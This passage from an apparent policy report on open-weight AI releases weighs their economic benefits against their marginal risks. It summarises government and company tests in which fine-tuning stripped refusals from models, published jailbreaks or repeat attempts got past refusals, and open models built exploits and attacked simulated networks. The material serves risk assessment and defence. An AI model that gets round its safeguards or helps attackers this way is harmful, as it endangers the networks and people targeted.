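| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The remaining 77% in July 2026 was mostly open models but included closed models from other companies. Such a large shift suggests that realised savings in 2026 were well above the 2025 figure, and that some previously unrealised savings had been realised. The size of the increase is uncertain for several reasons.

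Token counts are a poor measure of economic value. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that closed models tend to be used for high-value tasks and open models for high-volume, lower-value ones. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they chose a service that makes switching between models easy. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection puts three providers' combined share of API use by American enterprises at roughly 88%. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported that open-weight models were still far from the norm in corporate technology departments, although more popular in highly regulated industries.

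The price advantage at the frontier has also narrowed. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, it cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to do the same work, so Taboga compared the cost of running one full set of benchmarks: $2,437 for Kimi K3, $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Fable 5. Kimi K3 was 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the average saving the previous summer was 87%. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored slightly lower but cost only $640, so a firm whose work it could do would have spent more by moving to Kimi K3.

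### Why the software figures do not carry over

Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy and very little to run, but an AI model needs expensive computing hardware for every answer, even when its weights are public. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* estimates that renting machines to run the full version of Moonshot's older Kimi K2 costs about $29,000 a month, or $6,500 for a compressed version. That $6,500 would buy 3.5 billion tokens at the average closed-model price in Nagle and Yue's data, or 28 billion at the average price for open models from a hosting company. A firm that needs fewer tokens than that saves nothing by running the model itself, so it needs another reason to do so, such as keeping its data private. Capacity can also run short, as it did when Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it could not meet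 demand.

Models also have closer substitutes than most software. Many programs would stop working without one particular package, but a program that sends questions to one language model can often use another after some testing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models and found that only 23 scored higher than every earlier open model. The other 301 may still have been useful because they were smaller, cheaper or better at a particular language, but for general work a better open model already existed when they came out.

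Share price movements around the release of Kimi K3 are consistent with investors expecting it to take customers mainly from its closest competitors among open models. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares fell by 35% at Zhipu AI, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model, and by 17% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by less than 5%. Taboga warns that other news, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, affected prices on the same days, so the release may not have caused all of these losses.

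Finally, firms may keep an open-source software package for a decade and repair it as they go, but models go out of date quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models at the end of 2025 had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Prices also fell quickly. By late 2025, matching the best models of 2023 cost about a thousandth as much. A saving calculated from this month's prices should therefore not be projected several years ahead.

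### Savings, gains and benefits nobody has measured

The economy does not necessarily gain as much as customers save. If a firm gets the same work from the same amount of computing for $1 million less, it gains $1 million and its former supplier loses $1 million in revenue. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price gap to competition rather than to better technology, so much of their $24.8 billion would be a transfer of this kind. Taboga similarly concludes that open-weight models in general redistribute profits within the AI industry but do not eliminate them.

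A transfer may still be desirable, because customers may be poorer than the supplier's shareholders, and a government whose firms buy from foreign suppliers will count lower prices as a national gain. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) reports that small businesses use open models at a higher rate than large ones, though Meta commissioned the research and was promoting its own Llama models at the time. An estimate should list transfers separately from gains such as cheaper computing, better products and work that nobody could afford before.

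The savings method holds the number of tokens fixed, so it excludes new work, which may be an important part of the total gain. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a hosting company cuts its price for a model by 10%, use of the model through that company rises by slightly more than 10%. Some of this increase comes from customers switching hosts, so total use probably rises less.

Nagle and Yue's figures also leave out models that people run on their own machines, adapted versions, and what other developers learn from a published model. They think these benefits could exceed the ones they measured. Open models may also force closed suppliers to lower their prices, which would help customers who never use an open model. Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said that businesses were holding down their AI bills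 through both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is hard to tell how much open models contributed to those price cuts, because the closed suppliers also compete with each other.

Some firms care more about independence from suppliers than about price. Fitz Nowlan, an executive at the software company SmartBear, told Kulp that open-weight models avoid the risk of a supplier launching a competing product. A firm concerned about that risk might pay for an open model even if it were no cheaper. Nobody has reliably estimated the value of this independence, and a developer preparing a release can learn more by asking likely customers than by multiplying a published total.

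### From all open models to one release

The largest estimates measure what people would lose if a whole category of AI products disappeared. In an extreme example, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, asked American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The average answer in March 2026 was $124.50, although half the people asked would have accepted $11.40 or less. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. But when a developer withholds one model, people can still use other chatbots. The value of releasing a model is what users gain over their best alternative, until an equally good one would have become available to them anyway.

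For most commercial uses the calculation is:

*Added value = (monthly cost of the next-best option − monthly cost with the new model) × months until an equal open model appears − cost of switching*

Both monthly costs should cover the same work done to the same standard, and include staff time as well as computing. The next-best option may be another open model, an inexpensive closed one, or the new model itself if its developer would otherwise sell access to it. If the new model does the work better rather than more cheaply, the value of the improvement replaces the difference in cost.

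Suppose a developer expects customers to process ten trillion tokens a month with its new model, at $0.25 per million tokens. A closed model would cost $2.00 per million tokens for the same work. An existing open model could also do nine-tenths of the work well enough, but it makes more mistakes and has to repeat some steps, so its effective cost would be $0.40 per million tokens. The developer expects a competitor to publish an equally good model in four months, and customers would spend $1 million on switching.

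| How the developer makes the estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all the work with a closed model, for a year | 10 million × $1.75 × 12 | $210 million |
| Compare nine-tenths of it with the existing open model | (9 million × $0.15 + 1 million × $1.75) × 12 | $37.2 million |
| Count only four months | $3.1 million × 4 | $12.4 million |
| Subtract the cost of switching | $12.4 million − $1 million | $11.4 million |

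The first estimate is about 18 times the last. The numbers are invented, but each step between the two estimates follows from a feature of the real market. More than half of the monthly saving comes from the tenth of the work that no existing open model could do. A release at the frontier of open models is therefore worth much more than one slightly behind it, even if both attract the same number of users.

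The number of months depends on who is deciding. For a company deciding whether to publish its closed frontier model, it is roughly the capability lag minus the time since the closed model came out. Epoch AI put the average lag in 2026 at four months, so a company that published such a model two months after launching it would bring equally capable open weights forward by about two months. If a company's model would be only slightly better than the best existing open one, a competitor might match it within weeks. The developer can't know in advance when an open competitor would match its model, so it should calculate the value for an early date and a late one. It should also compare benefits and harms over the same period.

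Different users also have different next-best options. By Raschka's measure, the leading American open-weight model is about twice as far behind the closed frontier as the leading Chinese one. For a bank or public agency that will not use Chinese models, a strong American release would be a bigger improvement and might remain the best choice for months after a Chinese model overtook it. It would be worth much less to a start-up that already uses Kimi. A developer can account for this by estimating the gain separately for each large group of customers and adding up the results.

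The four-month cut-off will sometimes be too strict. A small model for a language with few speakers may have no equal for years, because no other developer has a commercial reason to make one. Firms that have adapted a model to their own work may also keep using it long after a better one appears, and the saving can be counted for longer if switching again would cost them more than it is worth. But if a competitor would have published an equal model in the same week, the release adds almost nothing to the economy, however many people download it.

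## Finding out what the release adds to existing risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, hacking tools, closed models and the weights other developers have published. A release that only duplicates an existing open model therefore adds little danger, but it also adds little to the economy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known method for assessing marginal risk.

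Measuring what a release adds to existing risk guards against judging a model by a frightening demonstration. If a model accurately describes a dangerous virus, that description adds no risk if an encyclopedia describes the virus equally well. An unimpressive model can still add a lot of harm if it lets thousands of unskilled people do something dangerous that used to take skill.

### The six steps

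Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. It has six steps, and an assessor goes through all of them separately for each kind of misuse. Take the worry that criminals will use an open-weight model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords:

1. Identify the threat. Say who would misuse the model, what resources they have, and what they would do with it. A lone thief after bank passwords needs different help from a government after military secrets.
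2. Measure the existing risk. Find out how much phishing happens without open models and what it costs the victims.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters, warnings built into operating systems, and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. If spam filters catch AI-written messages as reliably as human ones, better writing may add little.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against any new risk, including with defences that nobody has built yet. Some of these may themselves use open models.
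6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

In the fourth step, the assessor may also compare an open release with offering the same model as a service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming the service would be safe. They gave the code behind a recent security flaw to the closed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2, and both found the mistake. A company that monitors its service would struggle to treat such a request as misuse, because programmers ask the same question to fix their code.

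They then applied all six steps to two cases. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

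The low rating dates from February 2024 and depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have since become far better at hacking, so nobody should reuse the rating for a release today. Later readers can see from the assumption what to recheck, which is the main reason for including the sixth step.

The method covers only the kinds of deliberate misuse that people have already thought of. It leaves out accidents and the possibility that an AI system escapes human control. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, arguing that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They do include accidents, such as a flaw in a popular model that spreads to everything built on it.

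### What earlier studies had shown

Kapoor and colleagues chose one existing study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which steps it had completed. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The table gives the results for the three steps that matter most for marginal risk.

| Misuse | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing emails | Partial | Missing | Missing |
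| Cyberattacks | Missing | Partial | Missing |
| Disinformation | Partial | Missing | Missing |
| Biological weapons | Missing | Partial | Missing |
| Scams using cloned voices | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | Missing | Partial |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Complete | Complete | Complete |

The disinformation study showed that language models make false articles cheaper to write. It left out the cost of distributing them through accounts that social media companies have not yet blocked, which is probably the larger expense for a propagandist. The biological weapons study found that a model could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but did not compare it with what the same people could find online. Two experiments from early 2024 made that comparison and found no significant advantage over the internet, though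 the models they tested were much weaker than today's.

An incomplete study may still be right about the danger. Kapoor and colleagues say only that these six studies do not, on their own, show that open models increased it. The paper's co-authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all publish or promote open models, but readers can check the scores because an appendix gives the reason for each one. The scores also undermine any claim that the same studies prove open models were safe, since a study that never measured the added risk cannot show that it is small.

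### Open image generators and abuse imagery

The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues in 2023, examined child sexual abuse imagery. As Kapoor and colleagues describe it, the threat came from online groups that already shared such material. The existing risk from artificial images was low, since less than 1% of the material on their forums was realistic and computer-generated. Existing defences were laws and shared databases of known images, which help platforms find and remove copies.

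The evidence of added risk was that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators whose weights are public. Its developer had included a filter, but users who had the weights easily got around it, and the developer could not monitor or ban them. The study also identified several harms: children who had already been abused could appear in new images, offenders could claim that real photographs were artificial, and moderators and police would have to search through more material to find children in immediate danger.

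Later counts show how quickly the problem has grown. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The rise was much steeper for some kinds of material. The table draws on IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) for videos, IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) for reports, and Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) for still images.

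| What IWF counted | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that contained realistic AI material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 |
| Realistic AI videos | 13 in 2024 | 3,440 in 2025 |
| AI still images | 4,512 in all of 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 |

The last row compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), the row excludes videos, so it can't be compared with the 8,029. A separate service that helps children remove images of themselves had already received 420 reports of faked or altered images, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

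The IWF's totals cover AI material of every origin and depend partly on how much its analysts search. They show that the harm is growing, but not how much of the growth is due to open weights. The link to open models rests mainly on the 2023 finding about Stable Diffusion, and an assessor today would want to know whether that finding still holds for video.

At the fifth step, defending against the added risk, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody could stop open image generators from spreading, because many run on a laptop or even a phone. They thought authorities and platforms could still act against versions adapted for abuse and against the images themselves. British law now follows this approach by banning people from adapting models for abuse or sharing such models. InternetUA reports that developing one can bring up to five years in prison.

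A new image generator published in 2026 would add very little harm if it were only as good as the older ones, because those are still available. One that made much more realistic video, or ran on cheaper hardware, could add a lot. Most of the harm from ordinary still images came with the first releases, before anyone had measured it.

### Capability lag as a baseline

Evidence of this kind takes years to gather, but a developer must decide before the release. For cyberattacks, testers instead measure what a model can do and find out when other models could first do the same. The capability lag is part of the baseline because it estimates how long attackers would have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model without this release.

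The calculation is the same as for the economic benefits. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months in hacking ability, and a company publishes a closed model's weights two months after launch, attackers get an equally capable open-weight model about four months sooner. The added harm is roughly four months of extra successful attacks, plus any damage that continues afterwards. Defenders also have four months less to prepare. During that time, companies with access to the best closed models could have used them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model they could run without supervision.

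The most detailed measurement of this lag comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched each with the closed models that performed about as well, and compared their release dates.

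The first test consisted of 70 tasks, each covering one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had picked the 70 tasks from a set of 96 so that it could compare the results with those from earlier years. When it ran the full set with twenty times as many tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

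The second test measured whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps from first access to final goal, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. The strongest closed models that summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, came close to completing the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

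AISI concluded from the two tests that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks.

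The open-weight models were also cheaper. A simulated attack that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so real costs may differ. An attacker could buy about 70 long runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. The extra runs help most with the simpler tasks V4-Pro can already do, because repeating an attack that keeps stalling at the same point achieves little.

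AISI lists several limits. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and regards the network results as weaker evidence. Unlike a well-defended company, the networks had no staff or software trying to stop the attack. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The results apply only to hacking, so they can't support a claim about biology.

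Other groups have found similar lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. A Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI combined several hacking benchmarks into one index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March at 157 and GPT-5.5 from April at 162 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

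Epoch AI's figure does not show that the gap had widened since July. The two groups used different tests, and Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October, whereas AISI counted from each open-weight model's release, which gives a shorter lag. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI's December follow-up, found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks.

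That is a gap of about five months when the weights appeared, whereas on Raschka's general measure the same Kimi model was only 93 days behind even on 3 December. A company that used the general figure to plan the release of a closed model would therefore underestimate how much time defenders would lose. The lag in biology could differ from both.

A lag also doesn't measure how capable the models are, and being five months behind a dangerous model poses a very different level of risk from being five months behind a weak one. Open-weight models stayed about five months behind between July and December, but closed models had made exceptionally large advances in hacking in the spring, and by November the open models had matched much of that progress.

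### How the answer depends on the baseline

How dangerous GLM-5.2 looks depends on what an assessor compares it with. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

| Baseline | What GLM-5.2 added in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best closed model | No new ability, but an older level of ability that no company could monitor or withdraw |
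| The best earlier open-weight model | A moderate gain: it matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks where V4-Pro had matched Opus 4.5, and it got further in a long attack |
| No AI | A large gain, since it could carry out a third of a complex attack without human help |

A good baseline for a release decision is the best tool that the attacker could actually use for the task. For a request that looks innocent, such as finding a mistake in some code, that tool may be a closed model, because its developer would probably not notice anything wrong. For an attack on a hospital's network that takes many hours, the developer of a closed model has a better chance of detecting the attacker and closing the account, so the best existing open-weight model is a more relevant baseline. A government agency with its own hacking tools may gain little from either kind of model.

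The difference can be just as large in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025 and found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, did about as well, so gpt-oss-120b added almost nothing on that test. The scores don't measure how much any of these models would help someone who had only textbooks and a search engine.

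Researchers use the third baseline to measure the total effect of AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the damage that attacks such as ransomware against small firms would do if criminals got no significant help from AI, and then the damage if they used AI fully. The difference is the marginal risk. This is a sensible way to measure what AI as a whole has added, but if applied to a single release, it would also count harm that people could already do with other models.

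Developers can also choose a baseline that gives the answer they want. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether a company should include its own existing models in the baseline. A company that does could launch a powerful model as a service, count that service as existing risk, and then conclude that publishing the weights adds no new ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify a deployment on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use a variety of baselines, including human performance. Two developers can therefore both report a "low marginal risk" when they have measured it against different baselines.

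### When small increases add up

If each developer compares its model only with the one before, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but argues that nobody should approve an open-weight release only because it adds little risk beyond the previous one.

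Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year without AI, and each new open-weight model raises the number by 5%. Every one of these models could be released under a rule that allows any release adding less than 10%. After ten releases there would be 1,629 attacks a year, an increase of 63%.

The usual reply is to keep measuring marginal risk but also limit the total. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk and then judge each addition against it. In the example, a limit of 1,300 attacks a year would allow five releases, which bring the total to 1,276. A sixth would raise the total to 1,340, which is over the limit, even though the percentage increase is no larger than for the first release.

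Such a limit should be a number of attacks, deaths or dollars rather than a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The limit also needs a fixed baseline, such as the estimated level of harm in a particular year. Otherwise the harm from earlier releases will become part of the baseline for each new assessment.

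One problem with a cumulative limit is that someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable, and companies have been reluctant to say. Every company examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk in terms that outsiders could verify. A limit can also seem unfair to a later developer, who has to keep its weights closed because of harm that earlier developers caused. Keeping them closed may achieve little if a competitor in another country publishes an equally capable model a month later.

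The last point is true for one developer but dangerous as a general rule. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if every company includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. A developer that relies on a competitor's future release should therefore have evidence for it, such as an announced date, and should count the risk from its own model in the months before then as added risk.

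Some open releases could continue after the total reaches the limit if defences improve. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. If software companies repaired enough flaws to cut the number of attacks in the example from 1,276 to 1,200, the sixth release would raise it only to 1,260, which is within the limit. A funder or regulator could therefore respond to a rising total by paying for repairs before allowing the next release. Each developer would have to report both how much harm its model adds to what attackers can already do and how far the model would take the total above the fixed starting point.

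## Testing what an attacker could do with the weights

Assessors usually run an open-weight model much as its developer published it. But an attacker can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, teach it more about a dangerous subject, or connect it to software that the developer never tried. A worst-case test measures what the model can do after a skilled attacker has made changes like these.

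Developers have more often reported how many unsafe requests the finished model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that these figures describe only the released version, and their tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b show that this can be misleading. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers modified it, it scored above their estimate for human experts, about 20%.

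Testing the finished product makes more sense for a closed model, whose developer controls the filters and monitoring around it. For open weights, Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and that tests that change the weights come closer to the true worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that assessors need to study malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

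### Which attacker to assume

The result of a worst-case test depends on how much skill and money the imagined attacker has. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use a frontier open-weight model into four tiers:

| Actor | What they can do with the weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and try published tricks for getting around refusals |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine with public tools |
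| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build software that lets it carry out long tasks |
| Well-resourced actors | Do all of this with expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's |

An open release reaches all four tiers at once, and the stronger ones can equip the weaker ones. Removing a model's refusals takes some skill, but once one team has done it and published the modified copy, ordinary users can download and run it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

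Models with added abilities will probably spread less widely than models that have had their refusals removed. Hobbyists share uncensored models freely, but a government that has spent millions of dollars teaching a model to hack has good reason to keep it secret. A cautious developer can therefore assume that everyone will soon have a copy that never refuses, and that a few rich attackers will have a copy with added skills. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because these models are expensive to run and fine-tune.

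Developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that they record six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two tests of the same model can reach opposite conclusions if testers assume a lone student with a free month in one and a trained team with two years in the other.

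### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make a nearly finished version as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical experts, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could improve an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch. That attacker would fall between a professional team and a well-resourced actor.

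The researchers trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They also made two specialised versions, one trained further on biology and using a web browser, and the other on hacking puzzles that involve finding and exploiting a deliberate flaw.

In biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse requests. That version represented what an attacker might get out of a closed model by tricking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

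| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

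Even with the extra training, the model fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the other open-weight models, so part of its lead may have come from that training rather than from better original weights. When they tested the released version of gpt-oss without a browser, at least one open rival scored as well or nearly as well on most tests. Comparing the further-trained version with unmodified rivals therefore probably overstated what gpt-oss would add.

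The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3 on the puzzles. None of the models, including o3, completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. They usually failed because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network could expose the attacker.

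Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little, if anything, to the biological capabilities already available. This finding and OpenAI's review of possible threats and safeguards contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, though it involved an outside group in some of the tests and published the study's weaknesses. The training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were basic. The researchers had also not tried adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who improved on any of these points might have achieved more with the model.

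### What has overtaken the result

The study compared gpt-oss with models available in August 2025, and many stronger ones have been released since. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and the company's own Beam, on several of SecureBio's tests. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field. On the text-only part of a virology test, the top model, GLM-5.2, scored 56%, compared with 21% for experts.

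If OpenAI first released gpt-oss today, it would therefore add even less to what attackers can already do than it did in 2025. But comparing a new model with those already public can easily make a much more capable model look safe. Beam scored highest on the pathogen test, but only 0.3 percentage points ahead of GLM-5.2, and Reflection AI rated the biological risk of releasing Beam as limited, partly because comparable models were already public.

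The hacking result became outdated sooner. In 2025 neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Less than a year later, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed one on a different network.

### Government tests in 2026

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, about three weeks after its release. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the flawed software and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of possible steps it completes, from crashing the software to taking control of it.

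In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21% on this test, compared with 57% for Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview. It solved 39% of 285 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability, so those models' scores don't measure what the public can get from them.

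Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how CAISI worded them. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks that asked it to build working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but more often and in more detail than the American ones.

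CAISI did not test a copy of the model with the refusals removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The omission matters little for software attacks, because the released model already complied with requests to build them, but it matters more for biology, where such a copy might answer many questions that the original refused.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI. The closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI and CAISI used different tasks, which may explain why CAISI saw some refusals. Britain's AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that a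 few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their first results on 23 July 2026, four days before the planned release of its weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. The table's figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the American average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's result in the second row, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

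| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that the model used to run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

AISI had used this network in its earlier tests of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights.

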